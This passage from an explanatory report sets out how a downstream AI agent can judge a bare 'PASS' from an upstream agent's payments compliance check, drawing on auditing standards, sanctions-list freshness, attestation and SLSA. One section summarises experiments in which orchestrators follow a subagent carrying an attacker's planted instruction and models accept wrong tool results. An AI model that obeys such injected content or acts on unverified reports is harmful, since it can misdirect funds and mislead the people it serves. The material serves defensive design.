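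Newer models show the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with two classifiers that return only probabilities. On one classifier's most confident errors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated these errors.

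A second model can also introduce mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the strongest reviewers from a different model family did slightly better than same-model review, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the cross-model reviewers' 1,995 false alarms, 187 came from the reviewer's own training, mostly because it treated a real tool or feature as nonexistent.

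A different kind of check should help more. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a conventional matching program on pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources. The program too often matched records of different people. It gave a match score of 0.98 to two men who shared a name, a country and a sanctions programme, and only their identity numbers and fathers' names showed that they were different people. The models had most trouble with names in different alphabets. Combining methods with different weaknesses, or adding facts the first model didn't have, seems a better use of money than a third similar model. Jeffries's verifiers also needed the missing facts before they rejected false answers.

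### Spot checks

If reviewing every judgement is too expensive, the downstream agent can have a person or a stronger model re-check a random sample. If a share $p$ of all judgements is wrong, re-checking $n$ randomly chosen judgements finds at least one error with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Share of wrong judgements | 50 re-checked | 150 re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | more than 99.9% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% |
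| 0.5% | 22% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% |

Checking a sample of 150 judgements is likely to expose a careless agent but unlikely to catch any errors by an agent that makes 24 mistakes in 24,000. Even if all 150 are right, up to about 2% of the 24,000 judgements, or 480, could still be wrong.

The figures in the table apply to a reviewer that recognises every error. If 2% of the judgements are wrong and the reviewer recognises 80% of errors, the chance of finding at least one in 150 re-checks falls from 95% to 91%, which is tolerable. If the reviewer shares most of the first model's mistakes and recognises only 10%, the chance falls to 26%. A small sample checked by an expert can therefore be more useful than a large one checked by a similar model.

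Errors often concentrate in one rule, because an agent that misunderstands a rule will misapply it repeatedly. A random sample can easily miss these errors if the rule applies to only a few payments. Suppose nine rules apply to all 2,400 payments, but rule 6, on consultants, applies to just 60, and the agent gets half of those wrong. That is 30 errors in 21,660 judgements. A random sample of 150 judgements has about a one-in-three chance of including any on rule 6, and a 19% chance of including an error. If the reviewer instead takes 15 judgements from each of the ten rules, the chance of including an error rises above 99.9% for the same amount of work. *EADC* (2026), a benchmark of legal compliance, used this approach when a legal expert audited its AI judge. The 36 responses audited covered every type of risk, so the most common types could not dominate.

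One error in rule 6 is then a reason to re-check all 60 judgements on that rule, and probably not the other 21,600.

Huyut recommends sampling cleared alerts for review, since an investigator will look at the others anyway. In the payments check, someone will probably examine any violation the upstream agent reports before the company acts on it, but nobody will look again at a payment the agent passed.

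### How old the data is

A correct judgement can later become wrong. The effect of using a 12-day-old sanctions list depends on what the verdict is for. If the upstream agent ran the check on 5 October, its copy of the list dates from 23 September. The 500 payments it received are all from July, before that date. The main problem for those payments is that a firm may have been on the list in July and come off it before 23 September. To judge past payments properly, the agent needs the list as it stood on each payment date.

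The copy of the sanctions list is too old to rely on for the funds that the downstream agent is about to release. A supplier added to the list on 24 September would be missing from the copy. Huyut notes that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, requires such sanctions to take effect "without delay".

Some invented figures show how large the risk might be. If the authority changes the list once a week on average, at irregular times, the chance of at least one change is 82% in 12 days, compared with 13% in one day. But most changes don't concern any of the company's suppliers. If one of its 350 suppliers joins the list every ten years on average, the chance that one joined in those 12 days is about 0.3%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a study of guards for agents' actions, makes the same distinction. Blocking every action based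 on old data would stop many harmless payments, whereas rechecking the relevant fact stops only the harmful ones.

### Expiry times

An expiry time lets software reject old evidence without judging its contents. The upstream agent could attach these dates to its verdict:

```json
{
  "checked_on": "2026-10-05",
  "rules_version": "4.2",
  "data_as_of": {
    "ledger": "2026-10-05",
    "sanctions_list": "2026-09-23"
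  },
  "valid_until": "2026-09-24"
}
```

The verdict is valid only as long as the oldest source it depends on. If the company treats a sanctions list as current for one day, this "PASS" expired 11 days before the upstream agent sent it. If the downstream agent had compared the dates, it would have held back the funds.

The downstream agent should set the maximum age of the list itself, because an upstream agent could set it too high. It should also count from the date the authority published the list, because an outdated copy downloaded this morning could have today's timestamp.

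An expiry time limits the risk but doesn't remove it, because a supplier can join the list an hour after a check. A valid signature doesn't reduce the risk, since PCM accepted ten outdated claims that had one.

### Checking again at the moment of payment

Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". It is unusually wide for AI agents because a model needs time to read and decide. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes agents that look at a web page, think for several seconds and then click after the page has changed. This can happen because they can't check the page and act on it in a single step.

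The downstream agent can reduce the risk of relying on an outdated check by repeating only the parts whose results may have changed. Just before it releases each payment, it can run three quick queries to check the recipient against the current sanctions list, confirm that the supplier's bank details are the approved ones and make sure that nobody has already paid the invoice. It doesn't need a new opinion on whether a safeguard is appropriate if the hashes of the contract and the rule are unchanged.

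If the model makes these queries itself and then calls a payment tool, some delay remains. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore combine the two calls into one "fused" tool. A fused payment tool would look up the recipient and send the money only if it found no match, without returning to the model in between. Together with rewritten prompts and monitoring for risky sequences of calls, this reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The gain was modest across many kinds of task, but a fused tool should work better for a payment with one known recipient, because the developer knows in advance which fact to check. The sanctions list and the bank are still separate systems, so the supplier could be added to the list between the lookup and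 the transfer, but the gap would shrink from 12 days to a fraction of a second.

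## How a downstream agent decides whether to rely on a check

A downstream agent that looks up each recipient just before paying still relies on the upstream agent for the rest of the check. Auditors, banks and security engineers also rely on other people's work, and they have written rules for when this is acceptable.

### What auditors must obtain

Auditors constantly use records that the audited company produced. ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, requires them to evaluate whether this information is reliable enough for their purpose. In the text published by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA (2022), this includes obtaining, where necessary, evidence that the information is accurate and complete. If the information depends on an expert the company used, auditors must also evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity and understand what the expert did.

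The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has its own standard. Several rules in PCAOB's *AS 1105* carry over easily to the payments check:

| Rule in AS 1105 | Equivalent for the payments check |
|---|---|
| Asking company staff is not enough to conclude that a control works | The upstream agent's word is not enough |
| Test whether the company's information is accurate and complete, or test its controls over that information | Compare the 500 payments with an independent total |
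| More evidence of the same type does not make up for poor quality | Ten more "PASS" messages from the same agent add little |
| Results from specifically selected items do not extend to the whole population | The first 500 payments don't settle the other 1,900 |
| If two sources conflict, do the work needed to resolve the conflict | If the bank and the ledger disagree, find out why before paying |

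AS 1105 also treats evidence that the auditor obtains directly as generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. A payment count that the downstream agent requests from the bank is therefore better evidence than the same number in the upstream agent's report.

A newer paragraph, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), covers electronic information that a company received from outside and gave to its auditor. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. The sanctions list is information of this kind, because a government writes it and the company keeps a copy. The downstream agent could compare a hash of that copy with a hash of the government's current file. A mismatch would show that the copy differs,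 but not whether someone edited it or it is out of date.

Group audits are even closer to a pipeline of agents. A group auditor gives an opinion on the combined accounts of a parent company and its subsidiaries, while component auditors often examine the individual subsidiaries. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) regulates this division of work. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), the group auditor must ask each component auditor to report, among other things:

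- which financial information the request covered
- whether they did the requested work
- errors above a set threshold
- fraud or suspected fraud
- their overall conclusion

A bare pass contains only the overall conclusion. The group auditor must then judge whether the report is adequate and whether to review more of the component auditor's working papers. If the work is inadequate, the group auditor decides what else to do and who should do it. If the group auditor has serious concerns about a component auditor's competence, they must get the evidence without that person.

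The partner in charge of the group audit remains responsible for it throughout. The published report can't mention a component auditor unless a law requires it. If a law does, the report must state that the mention doesn't reduce the responsibility of the partner or the firm. By analogy, the company that runs the downstream agent would be responsible for the payment, whatever the upstream agent reported.

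ISA 500 will probably change soon. In August, IAASB (2026) proposed a revision with stricter requirements for evaluating the reliability of information. It is taking comments until 15 December. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version. The board chose principles over rules for particular technologies, so the new standard is unlikely to specify what an AI agent's report must contain.

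### What banks must obtain

The Financial Action Task Force's *Recommendation 17*, published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, lets countries allow a bank to rely on another business for parts of its checks on new customers, such as establishing who they are. The relying bank must immediately obtain the information the checks produced. It must also satisfy itself that the other business is supervised and will supply copies of the documents on request without delay. The relying bank remains ultimately responsible for the checks.

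Agents could divide the evidence in the same way. The downstream agent would get a short record with every verdict and request the underlying receipts only for a sample of verdicts or when something looked wrong. This saves a lot of reading, but the agent should keep sampling even when nothing looks wrong, to confirm that the receipts exist.

Recommendation 17 applies when the other business follows its own procedures and usually has its own relationship with the customer. It doesn't cover outsourcing. The upstream agent in the payments example is closer to an outsourced service, because it applies the company's ten rules on the company's behalf. The company is therefore supposed to control how the agent does the work, and it can require a manifest and a separate log. It has less control over a verdict from another company's agent, so the right to request documents matters more in that case.

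### What attestation and SLSA add

The same problem arises when one computer has to check whether another is running approved software. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a general design for this called remote attestation. One part of a machine measures another part and signs the result. A verifier then compares this evidence with a policy and sends its finding to the relying party. In the payments check, a separate recording service would measure what the model does, a program would verify the receipts, and the downstream agent would be the relying party. The measuring part must be isolated from the part it measures, for the same reason that the model shouldn't be able to write its own receipts.

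The relying party assumes by default that the other machine is not compliant. It acts only if the finding is authentic and satisfies the policy set by the relying party's owner. In the payments check, the funds stay where they are if the report is missing, unreadable or incomplete. An upstream agent can't change this by calling its own result sufficient.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe a simple protection against old verdicts. The relying party sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the signed reply must contain it, so that nobody can reuse last quarter's "PASS". But they point out that the values inside a freshly signed reply may be much older. A record with the right nonce could still rest on a 12-day-old sanctions list, so the list needs its own date.

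SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for showing how software was built, has a format that looks much like a bare pass. A verifier examines the evidence about a software file and issues a signed summary with the result "PASSED" or "FAILED". The customer can then accept the file without seeing the evidence, which may be confidential. *Source*, SLSA's page on verifying source code, explains that such summaries exist because the detailed evidence can be too burdensome to use.

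Unlike "PASS", the summary identifies what it is about. Before accepting it, SLSA requires the customer to check these points:

| Check on the summary | Equivalent for the payments check |
|---|---|
| A trusted key signed it | The signature belongs to an approved checking service |
| Its hash matches the file | Its hash matches the list of 2,400 payment numbers |
| The verifier is the one that key belongs to | The key belongs to this service and not another |
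| The resource is the expected one | The record is for this company's supplier payments |
| The result is "PASSED" | No violation and no gap |
| The security level is high enough | The check meets the downstream company's requirements |

Like SARIF, the format distinguishes an empty list from a missing one. An empty list of a program's dependencies means that the program has none, while a missing list means that the verifier makes no claim about them. The upstream agent's report needs the same distinction for untested rules.

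SLSA makes the list of evidence and the time of verification optional, but a payments check would need both. An earlier version required the time. The summary also gives no protection if an attacker or a dishonest employee controls the verifier, so customers have to choose verifiers carefully. A hash of a software file covers every byte, but a hash of a payments list is useful only after someone has established which payments belong to the quarter.

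### How agents treat reports from other agents

These rules assume that the relying party weighs the evidence, but agents often don't. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested orchestrators, agents that assign work to other agents and act on the results. In each of the 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator had four subagents available. Three worked for the user, and one had a risky goal, such as following an instruction that an attacker had planted in a web page. The researchers tested 16 combinations of eight models and three harnesses, which produced 27,826 valid runs.

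When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still took the risky subagent's advice or let it do the work in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs under this kind of failure, so the rates for single systems may be based on few cases. An AI judge scored the runs, and its scores agreed reasonably but not perfectly with those of human experts.

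When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, it adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of tasks, down from 63.8%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread further fell by only five percentage points. A safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0%.

Labels had a large effect. The harness displayed whether each subagent belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. When Mao and colleagues reversed these labels without changing the models behind them, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. They also tried three remedies with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3: hiding the identity labels, proving that the displayed identities were genuine, and forcing a check before any change to the workspace. Higher scores mean more harm at the end of the task:

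| Harness | Harm, default | Harm, hidden labels | Harm, proven identity | Harm, check first | Seconds per task, default and check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 | 153 and 341 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 285 and 370 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 | 132 and 187 |

Hiding the labels helped most consistently. It improved 20 of the 24 scores (there were eight scores per harness), but it reduced final harm only in OpenClaw. Proving identity increased final harm in every harness, probably because it made the labels more convincing. Similarly, a downstream agent that sees a valid signature on an A2A Agent Card may give "PASS" more weight than it deserves. The forced check improved most of the other measures in OpenCode and Pi, but it barely changed final harm. In OpenClaw, a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks,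 so there was often little evidence to check.

The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when contradicting evidence changed the orchestrator's decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when the change came later. The payments example involves one incomplete report and no malicious agent, so none of these percentages apply to it directly. But they are a good reason to put the decision to release funds in ordinary code rather than leave it to a model's judgement of two conflicting reports.

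The form of a report can also influence a model. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a named item. The model could also abstain. In the trials below, the conversation contained a wrong code, with nothing to show that it was wrong:

| Study | Where the wrong code appeared | Wrong code given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
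| 1 | Tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| 2 | Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | Tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 | Tool result that the user had announced | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | Plain text that the user had announced | 60 of 60 |

In Study 3, plain text worked as well as a tool result once the user had told the model to inspect it. This casts doubt on the apparent finding of Studies 1 and 2 that a tool result carries more authority than text. A downstream agent's instructions usually tell it to expect a compliance report, so it may well accept "PASS" in either form. The experiment used one model and one artificial task, and the rate for tool results halved within four days for unknown reasons.

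With the "unchecked" label, the model gave the wrong code about as often as before, and when the record was correct, it used the code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the label. Bronder changed ten fields at once, so the label itself may not have caused the drop. In a separate run, the model had a tool that could look up the right answer, and it used the tool in all 144 conversations and was right every time. Checking carried no penalty in that run and the prompt was different, but direct access to the ledger's total still seems a better safeguard than a warning inside the report.

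Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models covers approvals relayed by an agent that lacks the authority to give them. Claude should treat such an approval as a report that someone approved, and should confirm consequential approvals against other information, especially before irrevocable actions. If the upstream agent wrote "PASS, finance has approved the release", the downstream agent would have to confirm the approval with finance.

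### What the agent can check for each claim

A pass on the payments check combines at least six claims. They need different evidence, and some of it must come from a party other than the upstream agent.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who must have written it | How the downstream agent can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accessed the source | Record of the query, its arguments and its result | The source's server, or a recorder outside the agent's control | Through a trusted recorder |
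| The source returned all records | Number of matches and a control total | The ledger's server and the bank | Directly, if it may request totals |
| The agent tested all rules | Manifest and a finding for each pair of payment and rule | The downstream company for the manifest, and software outside the model for the findings | Directly for gaps, and through a trusted recorder for the findings |
| The agent applied each rule correctly | Payment rows, rule text and findings | The ledger's server for the rows, and the policy's owner for the rules | Directly for rules in code, by sampling for rules that need judgement |
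| The data is current | The latest list and its publication date | The sanctions authority | Directly |
| Nothing else relevant exists | No record is sufficient | Nobody | Not at all |

The last claim fails because a cash payment, or one from an undisclosed bank account, may not appear in any of the three sources. The company can replace it with a narrower claim, such as "these are all the payments from our four known bank accounts". The banks can confirm that, and the downstream agent can then reject a verdict that covers only three accounts.

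### The record the upstream agent should have sent

The harness could have built a useful handover record from its own logs and the manifest, without asking the model for any numbers:

```json
{
  "request_nonce": "58203c...",
  "verdict": "INCONCLUSIVE",
  "manifest_hash": "e7a4...",
  "rules_version": "4.2",
  "checked_on": "2026-10-05",
  "pairs": { "required": 24000, "tested": 4000, "violations": 0 },
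  "findings_hash": "2f60...",
  "sources": [
    { "name": "ledger", "status": "partial",
      "received": 500, "matched": null, "expected": 2400,
      "receipt": "r-0417" },
    { "name": "supplier_register", "status": "timeout",
      "rules_not_tested": [3, 7],
      "receipt": "r-0418" },
    { "name": "sanctions_list", "status": "received",
      "data_as_of": "2026-09-23",
      "receipt": "r-0419" }
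  ],
  "written_by": "harness",
  "model_comment": "No violations found.",
  "signature": "a93d..."
}
```

The expected number of payments comes from the manifest. The findings stay with the upstream company, and the hash lets the downstream agent confirm later that nobody changed them. The model's comment has its own field, which the software that decides on the payment should ignore. The whole record is a few hundred tokens long.

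### Completing the check

The downstream agent's software can now work through the gaps:

1. It verifies the signature, the nonce and the manifest's hash. If one of them is wrong, it treats the record as if no check had taken place.
2. It holds the funds, because 20,000 of the 24,000 pairs are untested. If the record contained a violation, it would send the case to a person at this point.
3. It asks for the missing 1,900 payments and compares the new count and amount with the bank's figures. The upstream agent tests the eight available rules on these payments, which adds 15,200 pairs.
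4. It has the upstream agent query the register again and test rules 3 and 7 on all 2,400 payments. This covers the other 4,800 pairs.
5. It gets the current sanctions list and the versions that applied on the payment dates, and has the sanctions rule rerun on the 500 payments that the upstream agent had tested with the old copy.
6. If all 24,000 pairs pass, it does the final lookups and pays.

The upstream agent can do most of this work, so the downstream agent, which moves the money, still doesn't need to read the ledger. It can send back a list of what is missing, but it should get the totals and the sanctions list from their original sources, because a second report from the upstream agent may repeat the mistake.

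If the register is still unavailable an hour later, the downstream agent should ask a person, and the question should say what could not be checked: "We found no violation of eight rules in 2,400 payments. We could not test whether the suppliers are approved. Release $50,000?" The person may have a recent copy of the register, or may decide to wait. A person who sees only "PASS. Approve?" has no more information about the check than the downstream agent had at the start.

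### How much harm justifies a delay

The same gap may be acceptable for one action and not for another. Let $p$ be the chance that a violation exists now, and $p'$ the chance that one would still slip through after the agent completed the check. If the agent acts despite a violation, the harm is $H$, of which it can recover a share $r$. Completing the check costs $C$, including the delay. On average, it is worth completing the check first if

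$$(p-p')\,H\,(1-r) > C$$

Under the earlier assumptions for the partial check, $p$ is 8.55% and $p'$ is 0.51%, a difference of 8.04 percentage points. If the automatic steps cost $50 in computing and delay, the agent should complete the check whenever the harm it can't recover exceeds about $620. If a person has to do the work for $500, the threshold is about $6,200.

The amounts in the next table are invented, and each assumes that a violation would make the action harmful:

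| Action | Harm | Share recoverable | Average harm avoided by completing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the result to an internal draft | $200 | 95% | $0.80 |
| Schedule a transfer that staff can cancel until tomorrow | $50,000 | 99% | $40 |
| Send a transfer immediately | $50,000 | 40% | $2,400 |
| Make a payment that leads to a large fine | $1,000,000 | 0% | $80,000 |

Scheduling the transfer is a sensible compromise because the agent can complete the check before the deadline. But the 99% figure holds only if someone or something cancels the transfer when a problem appears. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases once a dangerous action was complete. An agent should therefore base $r$ on how often the company has recovered such payments, rather than on whether recovery is possible in theory.

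The threshold also changes as the upstream agent tests more of the rules. Once it has tested eight rules on all 2,400 payments, the chance of a violation is about 2.6%. If a person could test the last two rules for $500, that review would be worth paying for only if the fine were above about $24,000. The agent should clearly still ask for the review if the fine is a million dollars. It should never use this calculation to decide whether to skip the sanctions lookup, because the law forbids payments to sanctioned parties even when the expected fine is small.

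Most companies won't know $p$ precisely. If violations are ten times rarer than the example assumes, the threshold for automatic completion rises from $620 to about $6,300. Companies may find it more practical to sort actions into a few fixed classes, such as "reversible", "under $1,000" and "everything else", and adjust the classes with experience.

### The costs of caution

Most holds will be unnecessary. Under the same assumptions, completing the check would reveal a violation in about 8 of every 100 partial passes, and the other 92 holds would only delay the payment. Automatic completion would cost $5,000 for the 100 cases, or roughly $620 per violation found, and human review would cost ten times as much. Staff who approve nearly every case may also stop reading the questions. A company can reduce the number of holds and their cost by fixing the common causes of partial checks, such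 as a page limit that cuts off every ledger query.

The company can also use the records to see how often a hold reveals a violation. If 100 holds reveal one violation instead of eight, it can raise the threshold.

Computing costs matter mainly for rules that need a model's judgement. If two of the eight rules need it, completing the check takes 3,800 more judgements, which would cost $38 at one cent each. A model may also raise false alarms, which the figures above don't include. Each could delay a legitimate payment until someone reviews it.

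Another drawback of a spot check is that it discloses more data. The handover record contains only counts, dates and hashes, but spot-checking 150 judgements requires the payments themselves. If the other company shouldn't see them, both sides can choose an independent verifier that examines the evidence and returns only a signed result, as in SLSA, though the downstream agent then has to trust the verifier.

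Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping the relying party's policy confidential too, because an attacker could use it to learn how to avoid the defences. An employee who knows that the downstream agent skips the full check below $620 could split a larger payment into several of $600. The software should therefore apply the threshold to the total a supplier receives over a period, and run the full check on a few randomly chosen small payments.
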